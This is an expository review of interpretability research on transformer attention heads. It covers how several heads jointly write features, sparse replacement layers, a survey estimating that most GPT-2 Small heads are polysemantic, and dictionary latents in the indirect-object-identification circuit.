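When several heads write a latent, they may be redundant, each doing the same job on the same inputs. They may do slightly different jobs that add up, with each head covering some of the cases. Or the heads may do the job only in combination, so that no single head's contribution tracks what the latent tracks.

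Suppose two heads produce a "Which" latent whose pre-activation is 2 throughout the question and 0 afterward. The table gives their contributions in each case, with the first head's listed first.

| Position | Redundant copies | Different jobs | Combination only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after "Which" | 1 + 1 | 2 + 0 | 2 + 0 |
| Later in the question | 1 + 1 | 0 + 2 | 2 + 0 |
| After the question mark | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 2 − 2 |

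In the last column, the first head contributes after any earlier "Which", even if the question has ended, and the second head subtracts that contribution after a question mark. Neither head detects that the text is inside a question.

All three versions of the latent fire at the same positions, and summary statistics don't separate them well. Suppose the first two kinds of position are equally common. Each head's share of the variance at positions where the latent fires is then 50%, both for redundant copies and for different jobs. For the combination, the shares are 100% and 0%, because the second head acts only where the latent is silent. So if three heads each supply more than 10%, we can't tell whether they are copies or do different jobs, and we could miss a further head that switches the latent off.

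Removing one head at a time would be more informative. The latent should weaken everywhere if the heads are redundant, but if they have different roles, it should disappear in some parts of the question and stay unchanged in others. If the heads work in combination, removing the second head should leave the latent active after the question has ended.

Kissane and colleagues suggest that having several heads write the same feature could protect against errors. If most heads have several jobs, a head's other jobs will sometimes interfere, but this is unlikely to happen to all the heads at once. A reader of their early write-up suggested instead that each head can write in only so many directions, and once it has used them up, the model may need other heads for further features. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* found that training constrains only the sum of the heads' contributions,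 so when heads write a feature in combination, nothing forces each head's part to make sense alone.

The main evidence that the heads writing the real "Which" latent are not redundant copies is that they attend differently. In one text with two "Which" tokens, head 1.7 attended mostly to the more recent one, while head 1.3 attended about equally to both, so the heads must have different QK computations.

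But different attention patterns can carry the same information. Suppose that within each head, the two "Which" tokens have the same value vector v. A head that puts weight 0.8 on the later token and 0.1 on the earlier one copies 0.9v from them, and so does a head that puts 0.45 on each. The tracing experiment makes it plausible that the value vectors are the same, since the important signal at "Which" seemed to be the word's identity, which doesn't differ between the two positions.

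The heads could also attend to "Which" because they follow different rules that usually pick out the same word. The researchers mention that one head might always attend to the first token of the sentence, and another to the token after the most recent question mark. Both rules pick out "Which" in a list of questions that all begin with that word. For "In 1990, which team won?", the first rule picks out "In", so only a head with some other rule could supply the signal. Whether two such heads share one job depends on whether a job is defined by the rule or by its usual result.

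Kissane and colleagues therefore left the question open. They said the "Which" latent was not a clean case study, and thought it more useful to work out what the heads do in a few such cases before trying to define the term precisely. Many of their other latents also rely on several heads, but they examined those less closely.

### Splitting a layer into thousands of small heads

He and colleagues took attention-head superposition as a working hypothesis and designed a method to undo it. They train a replacement layer of small heads, called Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), to predict the original layer's output from the same input. If several original heads jointly perform a function, a single small head should ideally learn to perform it.

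Each small head h reads a single number from every source position and combines these numbers with its own attention pattern:

z_t^h = Σ_s A_ts^h (w_v^h · x_s)

Here w_v^h is a vector that picks out one direction of the residual stream. At each position, the K heads with the largest z each write along one fixed direction w_o^h, and the rest write nothing:

output_t = Σ_h z_t^h w_o^h, summed over the top K heads

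A small head's output is therefore much like a latent and its decoder vector, except that its activation arises from only one attention pattern. A latent trained on z_cat reads the outputs of all the original heads, so if three heads contribute to its activation, there are three attention patterns to explain.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Small heads per layer | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
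| Separate attention patterns | 96 | 256 |
| Small heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters, original layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters, replacement | 18 million | 512 million |

Small heads share query and key weights in groups of 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama, so there are far fewer attention patterns than small heads. Ideally each small head would have its own simple attention rule. But performance dropped sharply when the researchers gave the queries and keys fewer dimensions than in the original heads, and separate full-sized queries and keys for thousands of heads would take too many parameters. The researchers acknowledge that a group with shared weights is almost the same as an ordinary head with a sparsity constraint on each dimension of its output.

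One test checked whether the replacement simply relearns the original attention patterns. The replacement left 12.4% of the output's variance unexplained when its query and key weights were copied from the original and kept fixed, and 11.3% when they started at random and were trained. The trained weights therefore capture something that the original weights lack, but the difference is small, so the original patterns already account for most of the replacement's performance.

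He and colleagues measured how widely the function of each small head in Pythia-160M is spread across the original heads. They expressed each small head's output as a combination of the original heads' outputs, then counted how many original heads it takes to account for more than 90% of it, averaging over more than a million tokens. About half of the small heads come mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three, and an eighth from more than three. These proportions show no clear trend across layers.

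By this count, about half of the units are spread over more than one head. The figure in the paper's main text is about 25%, which would be consistent if it includes only units that involve three or more heads. The share also depends on the 90% cutoff, since a unit that gets 88% of its output from one head counts as spread over two.

The "you" induction unit is spread more evenly across heads than induction as a whole. It draws about equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7, but when the researchers measured each original head's contribution to induction in general, head 5.0 scored 4.00 and head 5.7 only 0.62. They raise but don't answer the question of why some behaviors, including induction, depend mostly on one head while others are spread across several.

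These counts support one half of the superposition hypothesis, that single jobs are spread over several heads. They are weaker evidence for the other half, that a layer performs more jobs than it has heads, because the researchers chose the number of small heads in advance. The counts also don't distinguish redundant copies from different jobs or combinations.

Arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B gives a clear example of heads working in combination, though these are small heads, not original ones. For the prompt "36+62=", three small heads in one layer together identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three more heads together identify 62 in the same way. One responds to numbers ending in 2, another to numbers between 55 and 99, and a third to numbers between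 38 and 63.

The small heads were about as easy to interpret as the latents of sparse autoencoders of the same size. GPT-4o wrote a description of each unit from its strongest examples, then tried to use that description to predict the unit's behavior on other text. In 24 comparisons across the layers of Pythia-160M, the small heads scored significantly better in 6 and the latents in 3. The other 15 showed no significant difference. With so many comparisons, one or two of the differences could be due to chance. Both scored lower in the deeper layers.

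Lorsa has some of the same weaknesses as the dictionaries. Most small heads are inactive, as are most latents in the attention dictionaries that He and colleagues trained for comparison. Lorsa generally leaves more variance unexplained than a sparse autoencoder does, partly because predicting a layer's output from its input is harder than reconstructing the input itself. The two methods also tend to make large errors on the same tokens, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. And because Lorsa replaces one layer at a time, it can't detect a computation spread over heads in different layers.

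### Head specialization in a vision transformer

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (March 2026), Melander, Alaoui and colleagues measured how the work is divided among attention heads on each input. They studied ViT-B, a transformer that classifies images by cutting them into patches and treating the patches as tokens. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each. They took their measurements after attention and before the output projection, the same site as z_cat.

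Besides studying the activations, they estimated how much each coordinate contributed to the score of the class the model predicted. To do this, they moved the input in ten steps from a baseline to the actual image and accumulated the gradients along the way. They then summed the contributions over all patches and over each head's coordinates, which gave 12 totals per image.

To measure how concentrated these totals are, they used the Hoyer index. For a vector c with n entries, it is

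(√n − ||c||₁ / ||c||₂) / (√n − 1)

The index is 0 if all entries are equal in size and 1 if only one is nonzero. It would be 0.70 if three of the twelve heads contributed equally and the others contributed nothing. As a baseline, the researchers computed the index for 12 random groups of coordinates. If the division into heads made no difference, real heads would score the same as random groups.

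Real heads scored only slightly higher, and the increase was well within the variation from image to image. Individual coordinates were much more concentrated, with an index sometimes above 0.5. Melander and colleagues conclude that the heads are "minimally specialized" and that the coordinates important for an image are spread across heads.

Sparse autoencoders trained on the contributions found groups of coordinates that drive the output together. In attention layers, these groups matched image classes better than single coordinates did. Removing the group for a class in the last few layers lowered performance on that class more than on others. The effect was modest because removing a whole attention layer lowers performance by only about 10%.

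The conclusion about specialization is stronger than the measurement supports. The index measures whether a few heads account for most of the contribution on an image, which doesn't show whether the heads have different functions. If twelve heads had twelve different functions and every image used all of them equally, the index would be 0. Summing over patches also hides any head that specializes in one part of the image, and positive and negative contributions within a head can cancel.

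The comparison with image-to-image variation shows that the difference is small for any one image, but a small difference can still be consistent over thousands of images.

The result also doesn't carry over directly to text. The method was run on one language model, Gemma-3n, but only to measure computing time. The counts from Pythia-160M are more direct evidence for language models. In Pythia-160M, about half of the small heads still trace back mainly to a single original head.

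## What heads do, and how many do several unrelated jobs

Several heads can share one job. Researchers call a head polysemantic if it does two or more unrelated jobs on different inputs. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues used their dictionaries to examine all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% are polysemantic.

### The survey

For each head, the researchers ranked the latents in that layer's dictionary by weight-based head attribution, which is computed from the lengths of the decoder slices, and kept the top ten. One of them, Robert Krzyzanowski, examined all ten latents for every head. For each latent, he could see the text on which it fired most strongly, the source tokens that contributed most, and the output tokens it promotes. He grouped the latents by theme and used those themes to describe the head in the survey.

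The survey covers at most 1,440 latents, or about 0.4% of the 344,000 in the 12 dictionaries.

In layers 0 to 3, most of the top latents respond to particular tokens or short phrases. Six of the top ten latents for head 0.1 are variants of "of". The top latents for head 2.3 respond to short phrases that follow a word like "both", "every" or "before". Other latents in these layers respond to tokens that come after "S" or "L". A few heads in these layers track topics, such as cars or solar power.

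From layer 4 on, the latents involve more grammar and meaning. Head 4.5 has latents for statements about what is typical or extreme. Layers 5 and 6 contain induction heads, but the annotator found the other heads there harder to interpret. Most of the latents for head 7.9 concern reasoning and justification, in phrases like "just because" and "in fact". Head 8.5 handles paired constructions such as "either A or B".

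Layer 9 has some of the most abstract latents. Head 9.0, for example, has latents for what is happening to time and for things people do with their eyes. Layer 10 still has abstract themes, including counterfactuals such as "would have". Layer 11 returns mostly to grammatical adjustments and two-token completions, though head 11.3 tracks context over longer distances. Latents for single tokens and pieces of web addresses also appear in the later layers, so the trend describes only what is distinctive about each layer. The annotator judged how abstract the latents were and did not measure it.

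### Known heads and new candidates

The researchers matched latents to known heads in two ways. In the survey, they started from a head and looked at its top latents. They also read randomly chosen latents from each layer and checked which heads had the largest decoder slices. The table shows which method produced the evidence for each head.

| Head | Role | Evidence from the survey | Evidence from sampled latents |
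|---|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | Previous-token | All ten latents fit | None reported |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | Eight of ten fit | Layer 3 latents that fire on repeated tokens |
| 0.5 | Duplicate-token | Nine of ten fit | None reported |
| 9.1 | Successor | Listed as a match, without a count | Layer 9 latents that promote the next item in a series |
| 9.9 | Name-mover | All ten fit "copying, usually names, with some induction" | Layer 9 latents that predict a name from the context |
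| 10.7 | Copy-suppression | Listed as a match, without a count | Layer 10 latents that lower the logit of an earlier token |
| 8.1 | Preposition copier (new) | All ten fit | None reported |

The two entries without a count come from *We Inspected Every Head In GPT-2 Small using SAEs* (robertzk, 2024), the first write-up of the survey. That write-up also lists five induction heads in layers 5, 6 and 7.

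A duplicate-token latent fires on the second copy of a token, and an induction latent may too. DFA by source position points to the earlier copy for a duplicate-token latent, but to the token after that copy for an induction latent. One successor latent in layer 9 fires in text such as "aged 16 to", gets its input from the "16", and promotes "17". The name-mover latents rely on heads 9.6 and 9.9. They were common enough among the first 30 latents sampled that the researchers thought they might account for a surprisingly large part of what the late attention layers do. One layer 10 latent lowers the logit of "paper" when that word has already appeared.

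The survey's matches are somewhat better evidence than those from sampled latents. According to robertzk, the annotator mostly didn't know in advance which heads others had studied, so he was not just finding what he expected at 4.11 or 3.0. When the researchers read the sampled latents, they already knew about induction, succession and copy suppression, and acknowledged that this made those behaviors easier to spot. One latent predicts "half" in phrases like "two and a half". This surprised them because the obvious way to detect such a phrase is to check both that the current words are "and a" and that a number came before them, which seems better suited to an MLP than to an attention layer.

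The survey did not recover every known role. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary-and-John task has previous-token heads in layers 2 and 4, but the survey names only head 4.11 as one. It describes the notable layer 2 heads in terms of phrases and topics, though some of these labels may describe previous-token behavior. The "follows Dave" latent, which records what the previous token was, has its highest attribution score for head 2.2. Some heads in the circuit had no top latents that matched their role there, and the researchers suggested that this role might not be their main one.

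The clearest of the new candidates is head 8.1, the preposition copier. For each of its ten latents, the source token that contributes most is a preposition such as "with", "for" or "to", and the latent promotes that same preposition. The head therefore seems to reuse prepositions from earlier in the text. This hypothesis is based on the head's latents, and one could test it by removing the head and measuring the loss on repeated prepositions.

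Working from the first layer to the last, the annotator found that 39 of the 144 heads, spread throughout the model, had a surprising theme that no earlier head had shown. Head 10.4, for instance, has latents for separators such as the colon in a time, the hyphen in a phone number, and the period in a counter.

### From ten latents to "at least 90%"

The annotator sorted the heads into four groups by how closely their ten latents were related.

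| The head's ten latents | Heads | Share of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6% |
| Two clear themes | 4 | 2.8% |
| Anything else | 118 | 81.9% |

Kissane and colleagues label only the last group "polysemantic" in their table, which gives the figure of 81.9%. Their headline estimate includes every head outside the first group, for a total of 130 heads, or 90.3%. This adds the four heads with two themes, which are polysemantic by definition, and the eight with one or two exceptions. If those exceptions are mistakes, the estimate falls to 122 heads, or 84.7%.

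Spelled out, the argument for "at least 90%" runs as follows.

1. The ten latents with the highest attribution scores for a head show things that the head does.
2. If one of them is unrelated to the others, the head does at least two unrelated jobs.
3. The annotator can tell whether latents are related.
4. In 130 of the 144 heads, he found at least one latent that was unrelated to the others.
5. The head may have further jobs that don't appear among the ten, so the true number of polysemantic heads is at least 130.

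The last step is sound but limited, because a sample of ten latents can miss a head's second job. If 10% of a head's latents belong to a second job, ten latents drawn at random would miss it 35% of the time. If the share is 5%, they would miss it 60% of the time. The researchers therefore treat ten related latents as only weak evidence that a head has one job. Some of the 14 heads in the first group probably have other jobs.

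Overlooked jobs can make the estimate too low, but it can also be too high, because a head's latents can seem unrelated when the head really has a single job. So 90% is a lower bound only if the first three steps hold for nearly every head.

### Could misread latents explain the result?

Raters judged about 20% of randomly sampled GPT-2 latents uninterpretable. If every head had exactly one job, and each of its ten latents independently had a 20% chance of looking unrelated to that job, all ten would look related in about 11% of heads (0.8¹⁰). In the survey, 9.7% of heads fell in the first group, which is about what we would expect if no head were polysemantic.

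Random errors at a 20% rate can't account for the 118 heads whose latents fell into no simple pattern. At that rate, about 82 heads (57%) should have one or two exceptions, but the survey found eight. The annotator did see varied latents for most heads, but that doesn't settle whether those heads have several jobs.

### Whose latents are they?

Every head has ten top-ranked latents, even if its attribution scores are all low, so a head that contributes slightly to ten unrelated latents could look polysemantic. In the survey, the latents for head 1.8 have very weak attribution scores. If several heads have similar slices for a latent, as with "follows Dave", its presence in one head's top ten may mostly reflect what the other heads do.

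A latent can score fairly high for one head and still have much of its decoder vector in other heads. The highest-scoring latent for head 7.9 has a score of 0.49. Head 7.9 holds 91% of the squared norm if the rest of that latent's decoder vector is spread evenly over the other 11 heads, but only 48% if the rest falls on a single other head.

The ranking also introduces the opposite error, undercounting a head's jobs, because it favors latents that one head writes nearly alone. Jobs shared by several heads rarely appear in it, so a head could contribute to many of them and still look as if it had only one job. Kissane and colleagues say that they deliberately chose latents dominated by one head and that the survey does not detect a head's part in attention-head superposition.

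The score ignores how often latents fire, so a rare job can also count as much as a common one. Suppose nine of a head's latents belong to one job and each fire on 1% of tokens, while the tenth belongs to a different job and fires on 0.005%. The head would count as polysemantic because of a latent that fires 1/200 as often as each of the others. In a survey that gave more weight to frequent latents, the same head might appear to have one main job and a rare exception.

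Feature splitting can also have the opposite effect, hiding a head's other jobs by filling its top ten latents with variants of one feature. Six of head 0.1's top ten are variants of "of", which leaves four places for anything else. Induction head 6.9 belongs to the first group because all ten of its top latents are induction latents. But the researchers found 158 latents in layer 6 with a score of at least 0.5 for this head, and only 117 passed their behavioral test for induction. The other 41 might be induction latents that the rough test missed, or they might belong to another job.

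Ranking latents by variance explained, as the researchers recommend for any repeat of the survey, wouldn't settle how to decide which latents belong together.

### One general job or many narrow ones?

Head 5.10 shows that whether a head counts as polysemantic depends on the choice of categories. All ten of its latents track a context and promote tokens related to it. The annotator counted the head as polysemantic because some of the contexts are unrelated, but Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that one could also call it a general "context" head with a single job.

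They describe the annotator's choice as conservative, which is true for the claim that certain heads have only one job. But it is the less cautious choice for the claim that at least 90% of heads have several, because every head counted this way raises the estimate. The published counts don't show how many of the 118 heads resemble 5.10.

The survey also doesn't treat all such cases alike. The annotator counted head 8.1, which copies several different prepositions, as having one theme, and did the same for head 6.9, which predicts many different tokens by induction. In both cases, the latents share a rule but concern different words. Head 5.10 may also follow a rule, which is to find earlier words on the current topic and promote similar ones. All three heads have one job if we count rules, but many if we count the content they move.

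The annotator labeled head 9.9 as copying names with some induction, but still grouped it with the heads that have one theme. The two behaviors overlap, since an induction head that predicts a name also copies it from earlier in the text. Another annotator might have separated them. The survey had only one annotator, so we don't know how often two would agree.

Independent evidence suggests that a single rule can describe much of what a head does. *Copy Suppression*, a 2023 study of head 10.7, claims that copy suppression is the head's one main role across the whole training distribution. In the Mary-and-John task, "Mary" is both the likely prediction and a word in the context, so the head lowers the logit for "Mary" even though it is the right answer. Copy suppression explains why earlier studies of narrow tasks found heads that consistently favored the wrong answer.

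In the study's account, head 10.7 lowers the logits of earlier words. This explains 76.9% of the head's impact. The remaining 23.1% could come from other jobs, or from cases where the head follows this rule in a way the account doesn't capture. A dictionary splits the rule into separate latents for suppressing "paper" and other words, so grouping the latents by topic would hide that they all do the same job.

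### Testing head 10.2 without a dictionary

Kissane and colleagues also tested one head, 10.2, that seemed to have two different jobs. Some of its top latents promote a digit from earlier in the text. For example, if a caption says "Image 2/8", a later one that begins "Image 5/" is likely to continue with "8". Others promote plausible pieces of a web address, such as the string of letters and digits after "pic.twitter.com/".

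The researchers generated artificial prompts for each behavior. The digit prompts contained a noun and a digit, then some filler, then the noun again, and the model had to predict the digit. The web prompts contained a shortened link with a random identifier. The researchers zeroed each of the 12 heads in layer 10 in turn and measured the average change in the model's loss. Zeroing head 10.2 had the largest effect for both behaviors.

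This is the survey's best evidence for a polysemantic head, because it doesn't depend on the dictionary or on anyone's interpretation of the latents. Its main weakness is that zeroing some heads may do more damage than zeroing others, whatever the task. Testing a third task to which head 10.2 should not contribute, or using mean ablation instead of zeroing, would help rule this out.

One successful test is also weak evidence about the other 129 heads. The researchers chose head 10.2 because its two jobs were easy to see. When they tried to confirm the roles of other heads with simple programs that searched ordinary text for examples, the results were messier. Their initial descriptions often turned out to be too broad, such as "succession" for a head that dealt only with integers.

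### Two heads in a larger model

Anthropic's HeadVis study (Luger et al., May 2026) examined individual heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku by looking at where they attend across a wide range of text. Two of these heads had previously been studied for one narrow task each. One turned out to have several separate behaviors. The other also showed many behaviors, but they may all be instances of a single one.

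The first of these, the line-width head, sits in an early layer. Earlier work had found that it helps to calculate how long the current line of text is by counting characters since the last line break. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues identified three behaviors:

- From a line break, the head attends to an earlier line break, which is the behavior already known.
- The model's tokenizer cuts years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so "1776" becomes "1" and "776". The head attends from the "776" to the "1".
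- When a long word is cut into pieces, such as "interpret" and "ability", the head attends from the later piece to the earlier one.

The last two could be the same job, since both connect pieces that the tokenizer has separated. To check, the researchers collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs on which it wrote the most, then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. In all three sets of vectors, the behaviors formed separate clusters along the first few directions. If the head treated split years and split words alike, we would expect their vectors to overlap.

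The researchers use PCA to suggest hypotheses, not to prove them. The directions with the most variation may have little effect on where the head attends, and two behaviors may be separable only in directions the plot leaves out. But the clusters agree with the token patterns, and most of the examples the researchers looked at fit one of the three behaviors, so they are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic.

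Recognizing a head's behavior is easier than describing it exactly. The researchers put different years into a fixed prompt, and the head attended strongly only when the year was from 1000 to 1986, a cutoff their earlier examples had not suggested.

Earlier work had shown that the answer-selection head, in the middle layers, finds the correct option in multiple-choice questions and copies its label. But none of the texts on which it is most active are multiple-choice questions. They include code that classifies sentiment and conversations between two speakers. PCA of the head's queries, keys and outputs showed one continuous cloud with no clusters.

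In every case, the head seems to copy the content stored at the token it attends to, but different sets of latents lead it to that token. For example, the latent for being about to answer a multiple-choice question never appears together with the latent that marks the relevant token in the sentiment code. This would be consistent with many separate behaviors that look alike.

To test whether the head treats them as separate, the researchers multiplied a latent for "correct answer" by the head's key weights and looked for other latents that these weights map to a similar direction. They found latents that mark relevant content in other kinds of text. These latents are nearly orthogonal to "correct answer" in the residual stream, so the similarity comes from the head's key weights. When they did the same for a year latent in the line-width head, the closest latents were all about years.

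Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general job, which is to help the model repeat earlier content by finding the item that the text is about to mention. They are not fully convinced. They tested only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to check against every use of the head. "Relevant content" is a loose category, and a loose enough category would make almost any copying head appear to have one job. A good description would have to predict which tokens in new text the head will treat as relevant.

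The survey's method would probably have counted this head as polysemantic. Its outputs include answer labels, sentiment words and the names of speakers, so its top latents would seem unrelated. Luger and colleagues suspect that these behaviors share a way of choosing where to attend, but the top ten latents mainly describe what the head writes. If many heads in GPT-2 Small work this way, the survey's 90% figure is too high. But we can't estimate how many do from two heads in a different, much larger model, especially since the researchers chose the line-width head because its behaviors were easy to separate.

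A third head in the study fits neither description. Each of 185 test sentences listed several cities, all but one in the same country, and then named that country. In 98% of the sentences, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. On ordinary text, some of the head's activity followed this pattern, some did not involve places at all, and many examples were hard to classify. The researchers think they have isolated only part of what the head does with places.

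### Splitting a head into its jobs

Luger and colleagues say that replacing a head with several heads would test polysemanticity more directly. For the line-width head, this would mean finding weights for three new heads that each perform one of the behaviors, then checking that their outputs add up to the original head's output. The researchers have not yet done this. If it worked, it would show that the three behaviors can operate independently, which neither a list of latents nor a plot of clusters can establish.

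The test could fail for a head whose behaviors compete for attention. Suppose that a head attends to A if A is present, and otherwise to B. It might do this by giving A a score of 5, B a score of 3, and the start of the text a score of 0. Now suppose we replace it with two heads that keep the same scores, one of which can attend only to A or the start, and the other only to B or the start. This is how much attention B gets:

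| | A and B present | Only B present |
|---|---|---|
| Original head | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| Separate head for B | 0.95 | 0.95 |

When both are present, the separate head copies about eight times as much from B as the original does. The order of priority is a property of the whole original head, so splitting the head this way removes it. Luger and colleagues don't know how often heads have such priorities, because they looked at one pair of tokens at a time. Competition is probably weak in the line-width head, since each behavior starts from a different kind of current token.

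Even if a head's work can be split into several jobs, those jobs need not interfere with each other. A neuron can write along only one direction, so if it responds to both academic citations and Korean text, later layers need other neurons to distinguish them. A head's output has many dimensions, so it can write line-width information along one direction and year information along another, and later layers can read each separately. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can therefore be polysemantic without superposition. They haven't determined whether this is true of the line-width head.

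Polysemantic heads are less of an obstacle for dictionaries trained on concatenated head outputs if each head writes the outputs of its different jobs along different directions. The dictionary can then give each job its own latents, and a researcher can study them without first deciding how many jobs the head has. Luger and colleagues suggest trying these dictionaries on a few early-layer heads that are already well understood, where it would be easiest to check whether the latents match the known behaviors.

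Heads with one broad job are harder to identify from their latents. Each latent writes along a single direction, but a head that copies many different tokens has to write along many, so a dictionary must split copying or succession into many latents even if the head follows one rule throughout. Head 8.1's ten preposition latents could be pieces of a single copying rule, and the same may be true of head 5.10's ten contexts. Those latents were ranked by decoder weights, which don't show whether they share a rule for choosing where to attend.

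## Whether the latents take part in the model's computation

A latent can have a clear meaning without affecting the model's output. Autoencoders learn to reconstruct head outputs regardless of which parts later layers use. Suppose a head writes along a direction that marks texts about pets, but no later layer uses that direction. The dictionary may well have a latent for it that raters would find interpretable, but removing the latent would leave every prediction unchanged. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes that, in general, knowing when a latent fires doesn't establish that it contributes to the output. Testing whether it contributes requires changing the latent and measuring the result.

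The "board" latent passed such a test, but it mostly affects the output directly. Indirect object identification is a harder case because the relevant information passes through several layers before it affects the prediction. Wang and colleagues had also worked out which heads take part, so the results could be compared with their account.

### What the account of the heads left open

In "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 Small should predict "Mary". Researchers measure its performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The sentence can also start with "Mary and John", and the right answer is still "Mary". According to Wang and colleagues, the model solves the task in three steps:

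1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads (0.1 and 3.0) and induction heads (5.5 and 6.9) detect that the name has occurred before. They write a token signal, which identifies the name, and a positional signal, which points to its first occurrence.
2. S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) copy both signals from the second "John" to the last word of the prompt. The S stands for the subject, "John".
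3. The signals alter the queries of the name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), which then attend less to the first "John" and more to "Mary", and so copy "Mary" to the output.

Wang and colleagues showed that the positional signal matters, but not what it consists of. It could encode the absolute position of the first "John", its distance from the second, or whether "John" was the first or second name in the sentence. They left this question for future work.

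### Three latents in layer 5

To find the signal, Kissane and colleagues rewrote the layer 5 head outputs at the second "John" as a sum of latents plus the error term. They then set one latent at a time to zero and recorded the change in the logit difference. Over 100 prompts, hundreds of latents fired at this position at least once, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when removed. Removing the error term had a comparatively minor effect, so the dictionary had probably captured most of what mattered in these outputs.

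| Latent | Order in which it matters most | Proposed meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 7515 | "John and Mary … John" | Repeated token that earlier came before "and" |
| 27535 | "John and Mary … John" | Repeated token that earlier came before "and" |
| 44256 | "Mary and John … John" | Repeated token that earlier came after "and" |

The researchers also removed the latents only from the values of the S-inhibition heads, leaving all other paths intact. The same three latents stood out, which fits the second step of Wang and colleagues' account.

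*Attention Output SAEs Improve Circuit Analysis* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), a post on the same study, also reports that all three latents come mainly from induction head 5.5. The head's attention pattern looks like ordinary induction in both sentence orders, so it would be hard to tell the latents apart by looking only at the pattern.

The first two latents may be ordinary induction latents for "and". Such a latent fires when a token that earlier came before "and" appears again, as "John" does when it is repeated after "John and Mary". The model may therefore locate the first of the two names with a signal that normally helps it predict "and".

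Latent 44256 is harder to explain. In "Mary and John went", the token after "John" is "went", so information about the "and" before "John" must reach head 5.5 in some other way. The researchers suggest that others work out how the model computes this latent.

They found similar latents in layer 3, which contains duplicate-token head 3.0, and in layer 6, which contains induction head 6.9. They picked the latents whose removal did the most damage and only then looked at what made them fire, rather than searching for latents related to "and". This makes it less likely that they simply found what they expected.

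They acknowledge, however, that they interpreted the latents quickly. They describe the layer 3 latent as marking a repeated token whose earlier copy was followed by "and" or "or". But in their examples, "and" or "or" almost always comes before the earlier copy, as in "and Dagger".

The value used to replace a latent's activation in an ablation affects what the test measures. Suppose a latent has an activation of 2 in one sentence order and 0 in the other. Setting it to zero changes only prompts with the first order. If the two orders are equally common, setting it to its average of 1 weakens the signal in the first order and adds a false signal in the second. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) uses both kinds of ablation, mostly on one latent at a time and with the error term kept in place.

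### Testing the signal without the autoencoder

Based on the three latents, Kissane and colleagues hypothesized that the positional signal depends on whether the repeated name came before or after "and". They tested this without using a dictionary, by noising the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John", which means replacing them with outputs from an altered prompt.

The first altered prompt used different, randomly chosen names and added text at the start (such as "It was a nice day") and between the two occurrences of the repeated name. The repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". The second altered prompt changed only "and" to "alongside". Each hypothesis about the positional signal predicts a different result.

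| What the signal encodes | Names and positions changed | Only "and" changed |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute position of the first "John" | Lost | Kept |
| Distance between the two "John"s | Lost | Kept |
| Whether "John" was the first or second name | Kept | Kept |
| Whether "John" came before or after "and" | Kept | Lost |

The researchers scored the results on a scale where 100% is the normal logit difference and 0% is the logit difference with the two outputs set to zero at this position. The first test recovered 93%, although the altered prompt had little in common with the original. The second recovered only 43%. Together, the tests count against the first three hypotheses and support the fourth.

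They repeated the second test with five other replacements for "and".

| Replacement | Logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| "including" | 29% |
| "besides" | 33% |
| a comma | 35% |
| "alongside" | 44% |
| "with" | 47% |
| "plus" | 68% |

The drop therefore also occurs with connecting words other than "alongside", but its size varies widely. If "plus" preserves two thirds of the effect, the hypothesis that position relative to "and" alone determines the signal is too strong. The model may treat "plus" as a near-synonym of "and", or part of the signal may not depend on the connecting word.

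Like loss recovered, the score depends on the zero baseline. Suppose the logit difference is normally 3.5, falls to 1.5 when the outputs are zeroed, and falls to 2.2 when they are replaced with their average. A score of 43% then corresponds to a logit difference of 2.36. Measured against the average instead of zero, the same result scores only 12%, while the 93% from the first test becomes 89%. Much of the 43% could therefore come from restoring the average rather than from information about position.

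The noising tests identify what information the two layers supply, and the ablations connect part of that information to particular latents. Both kinds of evidence come from one sentence pattern, so the "and" latents might do something else in ordinary text, such as predicting "and". *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* cites earlier findings that steering (pushing activations along a chosen direction) can have different effects on different inputs, sometimes even the opposite of the intended one.

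Ge and colleagues (2024), working at about the same time, also found latents related to "and" in this task. Kissane and colleagues contributed a causal test of the interpretation and ruled out alternatives.

### Where the dictionaries failed

Before using any dictionary on the task, Kissane and colleagues checked whether its reconstructions preserved the model's performance. They replaced one layer's head outputs at a time and measured the logit difference. They also measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

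KL = Σ_y p(y) log (p(y) / q(y))

Here p(y) is the original probability of next token y, and q(y) is its probability with the reconstruction in place. The divergence is zero only if p and q are identical.

| Layers | Logit difference with the reconstruction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | About normal | Good enough for analysis |
| 0, 7 and 8 | Clearly lower | Information lost |
| 9 to 11 | Higher than normal, with a high KL divergence | Probably damaged |

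A faithful reconstruction would leave the logit difference unchanged, so the increase in the last three layers indicates reconstruction error. The researchers suspect that these dictionaries lack latents for the negative name-mover heads, such as copy-suppression head 10.7. Those heads normally lower the logit of "Mary", so losing their output would raise the logit difference. They did not test this explanation.

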